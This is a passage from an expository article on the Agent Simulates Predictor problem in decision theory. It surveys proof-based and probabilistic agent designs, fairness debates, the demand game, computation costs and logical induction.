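If the agent has both more computing power and stronger axioms than the predictor, it can still derive the forecast, so it still takes both boxes. But the predictor can no longer prove that the agent's system is consistent, so its short proof fails. A commenter on Slepnev's version expected that a consistent predictor would then find no proof of the agent's action. Friedman's lower bound on consistency proofs supports this. The predictor would in effect have to certify that a search of up to M symbols finds no contradiction, which takes at least M^ε symbols.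 Since M exceeds 256ᴺ, this is far more than N when N is large. The agent then receives $1,000 if the predictor leaves the box empty by default and $1,001,000 if it fills the box by default.

The same commenter called the predictor's extra axiom an unfair advantage, because the agent can't have a matching one. If two systems each proved that the other was consistent, both would be inconsistent. Suppose S proves that R is consistent, and R proves that S is consistent. If S were inconsistent, R could prove that by verifying the contradiction in S, and R would then be inconsistent too, because it also proves that S is consistent. S can prove this implication, and it proves that R is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is therefore inconsistent, and so is R.

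Suppose instead that the agent has neither advantage, so it uses PA with a small budget while the predictor uses ZFC with a large one. If the predictor looks only for a proof that the agent takes one box, the agent can reason that if it returns 1, ZFC can prove this by writing out the steps of the agent's computation, so the box will be full. This reasoning doesn't require ZFC to be sound. The agent therefore proves that action 1 yields $1,000,000, and takes one box. In LaVictoire's successful model, the agent needs to trust PA because the predictor also accepts proofs of action 2, and an inconsistent system might produce a false one first.

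A comment under LaVictoire's post partly defends the agent that loses. In both that model and Slepnev's, the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. As far as the agent can prove, the predictor might "prove" something false about it, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. The commenter still worried that the agent proves that action 1 yields $0 without also proving that it yields $1,000,000. If uncertainty about the predictor were the only problem, one would expect the agent to prove neither. The defense also doesn't cover an agent with both the stronger axioms and more computing power, which trusts the predictor's system and takes both boxes anyway.

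### The demand game

Extra predictive power can also cost an agent money in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes an example from Soares and Fallenstein in which a human plays against a UDT agent that can fully simulate them. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

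The human knows little about UDT except that it is a very good predictor. So the human reasons that if they write 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. The agent does foresee it, and 1 is its best reply:

| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human receives | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |

Writing 10 would be risky for the human, because the agent would get nothing no matter what it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0. Writing 9 is safe only against a good predictor. If two humans both wrote 9, the sum would be 18 and neither would get anything.

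The outcome is the same as if the human had written the number, shown it to the agent and left the room. Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to moving first. A commenter objected that the human predicts the agent just as well as the agent predicts the human. But the human relies on the general fact that the agent gives its best reply, while the agent works through the human's reasoning in detail. Slepnev's predictor likewise uses a short general argument about a program it could never run.

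A policy of refusing low offers, such as always writing 9, helps the agent only if the other player learns of it before choosing. A human who knew of this policy would write 1. But the human in the example has only heard that the agent predicts well, and would still write 9, so both would get nothing.

The weaker player can have an advantage even when the stronger player's predictions are imperfect. In a smaller version of the game, the limit is 3 and each player in effect chooses between 1 and 2. A player who writes 1 always receives $1. If the stronger player predicts correctly with probability p, a weaker player who writes 2 receives $2 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so writing 2 has the higher expected payoff whenever p is above 1/2. If p is 60%, the weaker player expects $1.20 from writing 2 and the stronger player expects only $0.60.

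Commenters pointed out that this resembles the game of Chicken more than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A car with a rock on its accelerator beats any intelligent driver, because the driver will swerve and the car won't. As the economist Thomas Schelling argued, a player often gains by visibly giving up some options. In the demand game, the human doesn't have to do anything visible, because the agent can predict that the human won't back down.

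### Whether the problem is fair

ASP isn't fair in Slepnev's sense, because the payoff depends on more than the agent's output. Two agent programs could both return 1, one immediately and the other after a calculation too complicated for the predictor to analyze. If the predictor leaves the box empty when it finds no proof, the quick program receives $1,000,000 and the slow one receives nothing. Slepnev had conceded in 2010 that no agent can do well in every unfair world.

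*Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* draws the same distinction. It starts from work on functional decision theory, a successor to TDT. Proponents of functional decision theory consider Newcomb's problem fair but admit that other problems are blatantly unfair, such as one that punishes every agent except those that choose the alphabetically first option. In ASP, the forecast depends on both the agent's decision and whether the agent's algorithm is simple enough for the predictor to follow.

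The problem's fairness depends on what the predictor does when it finds no proof. One commenter on Slepnev's post considered ASP underspecified because it leaves this open, and thought that the predictor would find no proof whenever the agent simulates it. If the predictor filled the box then, an agent could take both boxes and receive $1,001,000 by being hard to analyze. Another commenter suggested that the predictor search only for a proof of action 1, as FairBot searches only for a proof of cooperation, and otherwise leave the box empty. Slepnev expected the agent to take both boxes even then, unless it also limited its own search to proofs about one action.

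In a related problem of Slepnev's, the predictor runs the agent for N steps and, if the agent hasn't finished by then, assumes that it takes both boxes. The payoff depends only on the agent's output and running time, and giving the same output sooner never lowers the payoff. The problem is unfair by the strict definition, but an agent may be able to reason about its running time in the same way as its output, as some proposed solutions do.

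Commenters disagreed about whether the unfairness of ASP excuses the agent's poor performance on it. One called ASP ill-posed, arguing that a predictor may examine the strategy a decision theory produces but not the theory itself. In the discussion of *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, a commenter argued that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that ASP captures an aspect of bargaining. This commenter saw no point in defining a class of problems that excludes ASP, because it might be possible to solve ASP without doing worse on other problems. The person who had asked the question suspected that solving ASP would mean doing worse on others.

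The commenter argued that if one decision theory does well on problems like ASP and another does well on the rest, an agent could identify which kind of problem it faces and apply the right theory. This works only if the predictor can work out how the agent will classify the problem. An agent that simulates the predictor to classify the problem may already be too complicated to predict.

Slepnev had by then defined three equivalent classes of fair problems: games for a single player, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. ASP doesn't translate into any of them. None of the three covers ordinary programs without oracles, and Slepnev left open whether anyone could define a suitable class that does. One reply suggested treating ASP as part of a long series of similar problems in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. The predictor would eventually learn the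 agent's policy regardless of the agent's source code, so on this view only the policy matters and the problem is fair.

### The causal answer

A causal decision theorist can say that the agent in ASP does nothing wrong, because the usual argument for taking both boxes is even stronger there. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent doesn't know what is in the opaque box, and one can argue that taking only that box is evidence that it is full. In ASP the agent already knows that the box is empty, so it chooses $1,000 over $0. The simple program ends up richer, but defenders of CDT can answer, as they do for the ordinary problem, that the predictor rewards irrationality.

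CDT gives a different answer if the agent can change its code before the predictor reads it. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a CDT agent that is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. If the agent rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, both agents cooperate and it gets 2 instead of 1, so CDT recommends the change. After the copying, CDT treats the two agents as independent and recommends defecting. In ASP, a CDT agent that could rewrite itself before the predictor read its code would make itself always take one box, and gain $999,000. Once the predictor has read the original code, CDT no longer recommends this change.

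The philosopher John Pollock also defended a causal answer in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the Newcomb problem* (2009). He argued that the standard arguments for taking one box and for taking two both raise relevant considerations but are incomplete, and that attempts to complete them rely on incorrect principles of rational choice. In his view, an agent that considers how the predictor makes its prediction has a more complete argument, which supports a form of CDT.

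The agent in ASP can follow this advice exactly, since it can reproduce every step of the prediction, and it takes both boxes. But the same advice supports taking one box in Slepnev's 2010 version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor calls agent(). Even when the agent knows how the predictor works, the result depends on whether it traces the forecast back to its own decision or derives the forecast independently and then treats it as given.

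### Charging the agent for computation

Since the agent does badly by simulating the predictor, one might penalize it for the computation this takes. Around 2010, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass developed a general theory of choice with such penalties, for games and for single decisions. An agent in their framework chooses a program rather than an act. Each program has a complexity on each input, such as the number of steps it takes or the memory it uses, and utility depends on this complexity as well as on the outcome.

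Suppose an agent receives $10 for giving the correct last digit of a long calculation, nothing for a wrong answer and $2 for declining to answer. A guess earns $1 on average. The agent should do the calculation if computation is free, but decline if the calculation costs more than $8. Declining would seem irrational for an ordinary utility maximizer, since it could work out the answer.

Reducing players' payoffs according to how much they compute can also leave a game without an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show that this can happen in rock-paper-scissors if choosing at random takes more computation than making a fixed choice. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed choice does at least as well as a random one and takes less computation, so neither player randomizes. But if both make fixed choices, at least one can do better by switching.

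In ASP, let c be the dollar cost of simulating the predictor. If the predictor reads whichever program the agent chooses, a program that always one-boxes is worth $1,000,000, and one that simulates the predictor and then takes both boxes is worth $1,000 − c. The simple program is better even if c is zero, so the agent gains from choosing a program before the predictor reads it, even when computation is free.

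The charge removes the agent's reason to simulate the predictor, but if the predictor has already made its forecast, the agent still has a reason to take both boxes. With X dollars in the opaque box, a program that always returns 1 receives X and one that always returns 2 receives X + 1,000, and neither has to simulate anything.

Charging the agent for simulation may have more effect in the demand game. Suppose that simulating the human costs the agent $2. If the human writes 9, an agent that simulates the human and replies with 1 loses $1 overall, so it would do better not to simulate. A human who knows this can no longer count on a reply of 1, and might write 5 instead. But the agent could also assume without simulating that humans write 9, and reply with 1, which would again leave the human with $9.

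A forum commenter proposed applying the idea to UDT by deducting one unit of utility for each question the agent asks its halting oracle, and asked what algorithm would do well. The agent would have to decide which questions are worth the lost utility, and might need the oracle to decide that too. Halpern and Pass don't face this regress, because they compare the programs from outside and don't deduct utility from the agent for the comparison.

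## Deciding early enough to be predicted

In Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), the predictor has less computing power than the agent, and the agent loses $999,000 by doing computation it could have skipped. Several people have therefore tried to design an agent that still searches for proofs but decides to take one box after so little computation that a weak predictor can foresee its choice.

An agent's unused computing power doesn't make it harder to predict. An agent that could run for 10¹⁰⁰ steps but stops after a million is no harder to simulate than one that can't run for more than a million. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the relevant limit, which follows from the time hierarchy theorem, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Predicting an agent might take as much computing power as the agent uses to choose, but it need not take much more, since some program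 that runs for n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that runs for n² steps.

Slepnev's 2010 agent can't benefit from this because it always searches up to its full proof budget. In a forum discussion, Slepnev said that existing versions of UDT had no concept of "stop thinking". Even if such an agent finds a useful proof early, it doesn't know during the search that it will need only a small part of its resources. A reader asked why the agent couldn't choose not to predict the predictor. Slepnev answered that solving this one problem is easy, and that the challenge is to find a general theory that automatically yields the right choice here.

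### A simulator, a correlator and an executive

The design in *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* dates from March 2012 and divides the agent's reasoning among three modules:

- The simulator takes a program without inputs and runs it for up to L steps. If the run ends, the agent knows the output. Otherwise the output remains unknown.
- The correlator takes the code of two programs and looks for a proof, of up to K symbols, that they have the same output because their code has a similar structure.
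- The executive gives the other two modules tasks and budgets, tries to obtain moral arguments from their results, and returns the best action it finds.

The simulator and the correlator share their results. If the simulator finds that A() returns 1, the correlator can replace A() + B() with 1 + B(). If the correlator proves that A() and B() are equal, the simulator can evaluate a line that tests their equality without running either. The executive also accepts a moral argument that one action yields more than another, even if the argument gives neither amount.

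In this scheme, CDT is an agent with a simulator but no correlator. It divides its computation evenly among the functions in U() and runs each one for up to its share of the steps. When a function takes too long, the agent treats the output as an unknown and continues with the code that called it. It ends up with a formula for U() that contains several unknowns, including its own action. The agent assumes some probability distribution over the other unknowns and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

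In the earlier version of Newcomb's problem, agent2(), a separate program with the same output as the agent, makes the forecast. If agent2() has the agent's own code, the CDT agent can't finish running it, because it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on. The agent therefore treats the forecast as an unknown that its own action doesn't affect, and returns 2 however large L is.

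Slepnev asked what this agent does when the world program calls it twice by the same name, and whether it picks one call at random as "myself". The answer was that both calls share one unknown, so even the CDT agent takes one box. CDT's usual recommendation follows only if the world program gives the predictor a different name, though the code can be the same. Slepnev accepted this and called it a nice way of looking at CDT.

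The post then applies the full design to ASP:

```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    return opaque if A() == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

The predictor P() has basically the same code as the agent A(), but with a smaller limit on L, and it returns 2 if it can't prove with its own resources that the answer is 1. The agent's executive raises the budgets in stages. In outline:

```
def A():
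    L, K = small starting values
    while resources remain:
        run the simulator with L steps and the correlator with K symbols
        if there is a moral argument covering every action:
            return the best action
        increase L and K
    return the best action found so far
```

The agent's choice depends on which module succeeds first. Suppose the correlator proves A()=P() while P() is still too long to run. The agent can then prove that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and action 2 yields 1,000, so it returns 1 and stops. If the simulator finishes running P() first, the agent knows what is in the opaque box, finds that action 2 yields 1,000 more, and returns 2. An agent that started with its largest L would be in this position immediately.

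According to the post, the correlator should be able to prove A()=P() "quite early in the process". The post doesn't prove this, but there is some reason to expect the correlator to finish before the simulator. If P() stops at some stage, its run includes the L steps that its own simulator took at that stage. The agent's simulator is also limited to L steps at that stage, so it can't yet have finished running P().

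Showing that the correlator succeeds is harder. A() and P() go through identical stages until P() reaches its limit, after which A() continues alone. Their outputs match if both stop before that point, and they stop before that point if they can prove that their outputs match. FairBot's cooperation with itself involves a similar circularity, which the bounded version of Löb's theorem can resolve. Suppose a proof of A()=P() is short enough for an early stage. Then both programs find it at that stage, unless both have already stopped with the same answer, so A()=P() is true. If the budgets at that stage are large enough, the theorem implies that such a proof exists.

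The correlator in the post cannot make this repair. Comparing the structure of two pieces of code would not produce the argument, which depends on what the two searches will find. The argument also shows only that the outputs match, so the programs could still have stopped at an earlier stage because of a spurious moral argument for action 2.

Slepnev doubted that running code and comparing code are enough to find all the equalities an agent needs. Suppose f() and g() both take too long to run. The agent should still be able to prove that f() + g() equals g() + f(), and the usual way is to use a theorem prover with axioms for addition. The author of the post tried to do without one by defining addition as a program:

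add(m, 0) = m

add(m, n+1) = add(m, n) + 1

The functions add(m+1, n) and add(m, n+1) both equal m + 1 when n is 0, and both increase by 1 whenever n does. Their expanded definitions are therefore the same, so the functions are equal. A similar comparison shows that add(m, n) equals add(n, m). The step from "same definition" to "equal for every n" is a form of induction, so comparing code in this way reintroduces part of PA.

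Slepnev then asked how the agent gets from this general law to f() + g(), since the modules were supposed to work directly on the code they receive. The author conceded that the modules would have to handle arbitrary pieces of code, not just those in U(). A correlator that can do this is close to the general proof search it was meant to replace.

Another proposal, from a forum discussion of ASP, makes the agent look for equalities before it evaluates anything. The agent lists every call in U() to a program without inputs and tries to prove that each has the same output as A(). It then replaces all the calls for which it found a proof with each possible action in turn, evaluates the result, and returns the best action. Such an agent could be powerful enough to run the predictor and still treat the forecast as its own decision. Slepnev objected that a slightly obfuscated world program may contain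 no recognizable call to replace. The obvious generalization, as in Nesov's framework, is to look for any function F such that U() provably equals F(A()), but this can fail even in the ordinary Newcomb problem. If the agent finds the function that always returns 1,000, it may take both boxes, which makes U() equal F(A()).

All of these designs rely on the predictor having nearly the same code as the agent, or at least a provably equal output. That is plausible when the predictor is a smaller copy of the agent. But in Slepnev's formal version of ASP, the predictor is a different program with a different proof system, and in the demand game it is a human. In those cases the correlator may find nothing before the simulator succeeds.

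### Making the forecast unpredictable to the agent

Nesov's proposal from the same month doesn't require the programs to be similar. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov 2012) begins with the halting problem. No predictor can tell whether every program halts, because a program could run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite of what it forecast. An agent can do the same to an ordinary predictor if it has enough computing power to work out what the predictor would conclude. A predictor that forecasts only what it can prove will make no forecast about this agent, rather than a wrong one.

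The diagonal step makes an agent take any action it proves it won't take, which keeps the agent from predicting itself. In ASP the agent has to avoid predicting the predictor, so Nesov applied the diagonal step to the forecast. The predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and forecasts two boxes if it fails. The agent searches for proofs for M steps, and takes both boxes if it proves that the predictor forecasts one.

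If the proof systems are sound, the agent never acts on this rule. The predictor forecasts one box only if it has proved that the agent takes one box, and the rule would make the agent take both. So the agent can't prove within M steps that the forecast is one box. It may still be able to prove the statement it needs, which is that *if* it takes one box, the predictor forecasts one box. Nesov sees the same pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent shouldn't be able to prove early on that it cooperates, but has to be able to prove that the other player cooperates if it does.

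Nesov hoped this would leave the agent simple enough for the predictor to foresee its choice. The post lists a formal analysis, and a proof that both programs choose one box, as an open problem. It specifies the diagonal rule but not the rest of the agent.

Slepnev asked whether the predictor would just forecast two boxes. Wei Dai made the objection more precise. If the predictor forecasts one box, writing out its run proves that it does, and an agent that checks all proofs up to that length will find this one. The diagonal rule can prevent this only by making the predictor forecast something else. Nesov replied that the agent never searches that far. It soon finds the conditional statement, acts on it, and stops, and M is tiny compared with the number of steps it could have taken.

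The agent is therefore predictable mainly because it decides early. The rule would even do harm if M were large enough to cover the predictor's whole run. A forecast that the agent will take one box would then cause it to take both, so a sound predictor could never make that forecast, and the opaque box would stay empty. Whoever sets M so has to know roughly how much computation the predictor does.

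Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents that it should make unpredictable. Nesov answered that the post collects several uses of one trick rather than proposing a complete decision algorithm. Perhaps the agent should treat all events this way, as long as it can still predict them assuming it takes a given action. Nesov suggested that this combination might be what it means to gain control over an event.

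A comment under *A model of UDT without proof limits* raises a related problem for agents that use the diagonal step on their own actions. Suppose the predictor can prove within N symbols that the agent takes one box. If the agent's diagonal step also searches proofs of up to at least N symbols, it would find the same proof, conclude that it doesn't take both boxes, and then take both because of the diagonal step. Slepnev replied that the predictor in ASP has the stronger proof system, so it may have a short proof of a statement that the agent can prove only with a very long one.

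The commenter then pointed out that the agent would still have to rule out getting $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. That requires showing that the predictor is always right about the agent, which seems to depend on the consistency of the agent's own system. Slepnev agreed that this agent fails in ASP, but thought an agent that searches for statements of another form might succeed.

### A predictor that runs the agent

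Slepnev had more success with the limited predictor problem, the easier variant in which the predictor runs the agent for N steps and, if the agent hasn't finished, predicts that it will take both boxes. The agent therefore has to choose one box within N steps.

As in Newcomb's problem, always returning 1 would work, but Slepnev wanted one agent that could also handle similar problems. These included a version with the two actions swapped and one where the world program's copy of the agent's code has extra spaces and comments.

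The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* succeeds if N is large enough and the predictor can reproduce the oracle's answers. The oracle does all the difficult computation instantly, so the agent runs for only a small number of steps, with a provable upper limit. If that limit is below N, the oracle can confirm that the predictor will predict correctly, and the agent takes one box.

Without an oracle, the agent may be unable to finish in time however large N is. Suppose N is a number with 1,000 random binary digits, so that no description of it is much shorter than the digits themselves:

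1. The predictor's code contains N, so the world program is more than 1,000 bits long.
2. Any proof about the world program has to quote it, so the proof is also more than 1,000 bits long.
3. An agent that tries all strings in order of length goes through at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings before it reaches such a proof.
4. N is less than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the predictor stops before the agent finds the proof, and forecasts two boxes.

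The same happens with 2,000 digits or a million, because each additional digit doubles N and at least doubles the length of the search. The obstacle is the exhaustive search for a proof. An agent given the proof would only have to check it, which takes far fewer than N steps.

If N is large but has a short definition, a proof can mention it in a few symbols. For this case Slepnev adapted the agent that sets its own proof limit, and made it take its running time into account. Let g(L) be an upper limit on how many steps the agent takes if the longest proof it acts on has L symbols. In outline, the agent works as follows:

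1. Search for proofs of "if A() returns a in fewer than g(L) steps, then U() returns u" until there is at least one for each action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for one that A() doesn't return a in fewer than g(L) steps. If there is one, return a.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the largest utility from step 1.

The genuine proof for action 1 is short. If g(L) is less than N and the agent returns 1 in fewer than g(L) steps, the predictor sees the whole run, predicts 1 and fills the box. Step 2 is there to rule out spurious proofs, as in the original agent.

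The agent succeeds whenever N is larger than g(L), where L is the length of the genuine proof. Since step 2 tries every string of up to 10^L symbols, g(L) is doubly exponential. If L is 500, g(L) is roughly 256^(10^500). 10^(10^1000) is larger and takes about a dozen symbols to write, so a predictor with this N would predict correctly. The result shows that such an agent can exist, but no physical predictor could run for that long.

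A reader asked whether the agent has to mention its running time, since the limit would be implicit in any proof about what its actions lead to. Slepnev wasn't sure that the agent would find a proof without mentioning it. The world program makes it easy to prove what happens if the agent returns 1 in fewer than N steps. To drop that condition, the agent would have to prove that it will finish in time. The reader later agreed that this proof isn't obviously short, because an agent may easily prove a statement without being able to prove that it will do so.

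Slepnev concluded more generally that an agent can choose other properties of its run in the same way it chooses its output. For example, it can work out how utility depends on both its answer and its running time, and then choose both. A carefully written agent could deliberately waste time, or run for an even number of steps, when doing so increases utility.

### Proofs that mention their own length

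In a discussion of ASP, a commenter asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than N symbols leads to a payoff of only $1,000. The reply was that the agent can prove this but can't use it. Current versions of the theory have no rule that would make the agent stop searching or ignore a long proof it has found. Ignoring the proof would be enough, because the harm comes from acting on it.

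The commenter suggested letting proofs use their own length as a premise, so that the payoff from acting on a proof could depend on its length. Both the agent and the predictor could then prove that a proof that is too long leads to $1,000 or nothing. The agent would choose a shorter proof that leads to $1,000,000.

Writing the length of a proof takes only a few symbols, so including this premise adds little to a proof's length. But the commenter said they had no idea whether the proposal was correct, and nobody wrote an algorithm for it. Slepnev said that a decision theory should do this automatically when needed, but that the existing formalization didn't. The running-time condition in the limited predictor problem comes closest to a worked-out version of the proposal, since an agent's running time depends largely on the length of the proofs it searches.

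The problem has received little organized attention since. On November 30, 2026, LessWrong's page on *Agent Simulates Predictor* was still a stub, and the newest post it listed was about eight years old. The idea of ignoring a result came up again in a 2025 forum discussion of the claim that if one agent can predict another, the second can't predict the first. A commenter objected that this holds only if one of them deliberately acts against the other's predictions. Two programs can reason about each other without an infinite regress, just as a Python program can print a Java program that prints the original Python program.

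The commenter's example was ASP, where the more powerful agent has to keep its thinking steady enough for the predictor to follow. The agent could avoid looking at the forecast, or it could derive the forecast and use it for some purposes while keeping it separate from the choice of boxes. This would let the agent use its computing power elsewhere, but the commenter didn't say how an agent could work out which conclusions to keep separate.

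Another commenter on ASP denies that knowing the forecast should change anything. An agent can run a program that contains an accurate description of itself without knowing what it will decide. And if the decision is already settled when the agent runs the predictor, the real choice came earlier, and the question is what the agent should have decided then. On this view, ASP is the same as Newcomb's problem. That may be right about what the agent should do, but the proof-searching agents still need a rule that makes them do it.

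### Early enough to be predicted, late enough to trust the predictor

Abram Demski later argued that a proof-searching agent probably can't work out for itself when to stop searching. In Demski's version of ASP, the agent uses PA and the predictor uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The predictor fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent has much more time than the predictor.

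An agent that always stops after a small fraction of the predictor's time takes one box here and gets $1,000,000, for the same reason as the agent with a small budget in the previous section.

But this agent stops early in every problem, including those where longer thought would pay, such as a world that rewards the correct result of a long calculation. A better agent would decide for itself when to stop. In ASP it would have to reason that if it takes one box now, the predictor can prove it, and that if it waits, it will get at most $1,000. This reasoning has to take place at a proof length that meets two conditions:

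- It is early enough for the agent to prove that the predictor could still prove its action if it acted now.
- It is late enough for the agent to have checked that the predictor reaches no false conclusions in its limited time.

Without the check, the agent can't rule out that the predictor will wrongly "prove" that the agent takes one box. In that case, waiting and then taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000. Demski thought it very unlikely that any proof length meets both conditions, because of the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

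Suppose the agent has a short general argument that if the predictor proves that the agent takes one box, then the agent does take one box. Every proof in PA is also a proof in PA+1, so the argument also covers short proofs in PA. By the theorem, PA then proves that the agent takes one box. The agent can therefore trust the predictor in this way only if its own choice is already provable, and an agent that can prove its choice may then prove anything about the action it rejects.

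The agent could instead check the predictor's possible proofs one by one, but this takes too long. Suppose the predictor searches proofs of up to N = 10¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. An agent that has tried every string of n symbols has run for at least 256ⁿ steps. If the predictor must copy out that run, n can be at most about 415. To verify that the predictor makes no errors, the agent must in effect prove that no proof of up to about N symbols reaches a contradiction. By Friedman's lower bound, the agent's proof needs at least N^ε symbols, which would be 10⁵⁰⁰ if ε were 1/2.

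These figures don't prove that Demski is right, because the predictor might find a short general proof of what the agent does instead of writing out every step of the agent's computation. The predictor in Slepnev's version of ASP uses such a proof to predict that the agent will take both boxes. Nobody has shown that a similarly short proof exists for an agent that checks the predictor and then takes one box.

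The objection affects the proposals differently, depending on why the agent can expect the forecast to match its action:

| Proposal | Why the forecast should match | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, correlator and executive | The predictor has nearly the agent's code | Not if the agent can prove A()=P() early |
| Nesov's diagonal method | The predictor's proofs are sound | Yes, unless someone sets the stopping point by hand |
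| Slepnev's agent for the limited predictor problem | The predictor runs the agent | No |
| Proofs that mention their own length | The predictor's proofs are sound | Yes |

The limited predictor problem avoids the objection because a predictor that runs the agent's code can't reach a false conclusion about it. The agent only has to finish in time. The proposal about proof length is the most vulnerable to the objection because the agent has to prove that long proofs lead to at most $1,000, and that statement requires trust in the predictor.

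Demski's objection also depends on the predictor having the stronger proof system. An agent that uses set theory, like the successful one in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, could establish early on that a predictor using PA makes no errors. Such an agent could seemingly meet both conditions, even with more computing power than the predictor, if it had a rule for stopping there.

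## Probabilities in place of proofs

Demski's timing objection applies to agents that must prove that the predictor makes no errors. An agent with degrees of belief could become 99.9% sure of the predictor much sooner, for example because similar predictors were right in smaller problems.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a simpler reason to want such beliefs. An agent must choose between a certain 0.6 and a bet that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory assumes that the agent knows every mathematical truth, so it can only recommend calculating the digit, which is probably infeasible. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible, because the bet is worth about 0.5 to anyone who can't predict the digit. Slepnev's 2010 agent would also take the 0.6, but only because it can't prove what the bet pays, so it would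 take even a certain 0.1 over the bet.

An agent that assigns probabilities to outcomes can compare the expected utilities of its actions without proving exactly what each one leads to. For each action a, it estimates E(U | A=a), the utility it expects given that it takes a. It can therefore handle Soares and Fallenstein's example of an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the opponent does the opposite the other 20% of the time, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates.

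The expected utility E(U | A=a) is still undefined if the agent is certain that it won't take action a. If it thinks action a is very unlikely, the estimate exists but may be badly wrong, and the agent may never take the action that would correct it.

### Committing before the simulation is finished

Alex Mennen applied expected utility to ASP in *An approach to the Agent Simulates Predictor problem*. Mennen's agent estimates the utility of each action with gradually increasing computing power, and can commit to an action early. If the agent commits to one box, the predictor can simulate it up to that point and then prove that the agent will take one box whatever it computes afterwards, even if it goes on to simulate the predictor.

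Drescher, who devised ASP, asked what would happen if the agent had to do the long computation first. In one variant, the agent gets nothing unless it outputs a full simulation of the predictor before it names its choice. In the other, the problem description is encrypted, and the simulation is the key. Mennen thought that a modified agent could handle the first variant by splitting its output into parts and deciding which boxes to take before settling the rest, but had no good answer to the second. Another reply suggested that the agent use the simulation only to read the rules, and disregard it when modeling the predictor.

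A more serious objection concerns the predictor's axioms, which are stronger than the agent's. A commenter asked for a proof that the agent takes one box if it thinks these axioms are probably consistent. Mennen had none, and conceded that the problem was worse than it had first seemed. The agent might reason as follows:

1. If I take both boxes, either I have made a mistake or the predictor's axioms are inconsistent.
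2. I hardly ever make mistakes, so an inconsistency is far more likely.
3. An inconsistent predictor can prove anything, including that I take one box, so it fills the opaque box.
4. Taking both boxes therefore probably yields $1,001,000.

For example, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to taking both boxes because of an inconsistency, and 1 in a billion to doing so by mistake. Given that it takes both boxes, the probability of an inconsistency is about 99.99%, and the expected payoff is about $1,000,900. One box can't yield more than $1,000,000, so the agent takes both. If the predictor is in fact consistent and foresees this, the agent receives $1,000.

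The argument only works if the predictor fills the box when its axioms are inconsistent. It also requires the agent to be very confident in itself. An agent that thought the two explanations equally likely would expect only $501,000 from taking both boxes, and would take one. But Mennen didn't want to rely on self-doubt, because an agent has to trust its own later choices to carry out a plan with several steps. Mennen would have preferred to replace the conditional expectation with something closer to "what would happen if", but couldn't say what that would be.

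### Logical induction

Mennen's agent needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, a problem Dai had left open in 2009. In 2016, Garrabrant and others at MIRI provided one called logical induction, which works like a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. A theorem prover running in the background proves or disproves more statements every day. Betting strategies, called traders, buy and sell shares in response to the prices.

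A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible profits grow without limit. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. "Efficiently computable" usually means that the trader's running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. An algorithm can generate such prices by simulating the traders, each with a limited budget, and choosing each day's prices so that purchases and sales roughly cancel out.

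A series of programs might each scramble a number a million times and return the last digit. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in the outputs, the price of "this program returns 7" approaches 10 cents, because a trader could profit from any other price by betting on the whole series. If one can, the prices come to reflect the pattern, often long before the theorem prover reaches those programs. An inductor that runs for long enough also learns to trust stronger proof systems, so the agent and predictor in ASP then differ mainly in computing power. These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the prices may be far off on any particular day.

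### Actions the agent never tries

Let Pₙ be the inductor's probabilities on day n. The obvious agent faces one decision a day, and on day n it takes the action with the highest expected utility according to Pₙ. Garrabrant showed how this agent might fail even in the 5-and-10 problem. Suppose a trader with most of the market's money bets that the agent will receive nothing if it takes the $10 bill. The bet is void if the agent doesn't take the bill. Because of the bet, the agent expects nothing from the $10 and takes the $5. The trader then gets its money back and can repeat the bet the next day.

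*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) disputes this example. Once the theorem prover has shown that taking the $10 yields 10, even a small trader can bet on it without risk, and can bet enough to outweigh the rich trader. The post conjectures that a suitable order of proofs could make any inductor settle on either bill.

The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent sometimes takes an action that doesn't look best in order to learn the result. If the agent takes the $10 at least 1% of the time, the misleading trader eventually goes broke. The agent can use its own beliefs instead of random numbers to decide when to explore.

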